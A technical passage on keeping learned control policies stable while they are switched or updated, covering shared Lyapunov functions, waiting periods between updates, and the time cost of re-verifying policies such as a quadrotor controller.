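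Switching between policies does not cause instability if every policy lowers the same Lyapunov function. Perkins and Barto's controllers share such a function, so the learning algorithm can switch between them at any time. Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the same function through every policy update, and their certified level set never shrinks, so a state inside the old set is also inside the new one. The wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues has no shared function, but its proof relies on a limit on how often the learned policy can act.

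Another option is to wait between updates. In the example with two policies, keeping each one for two steps is enough to bring the state to zero. In general, the wait must be long enough for each policy to undo any growth that the switch caused.

Proving stability again for each new version of the policy also takes time. The check that Shi and colleagues ran on a planar quadrotor took 49 seconds, while a learning algorithm may update the policy's weights many times per second. The quadrotor would have to fly with the last verified policy while the algorithm trains the next one separately.
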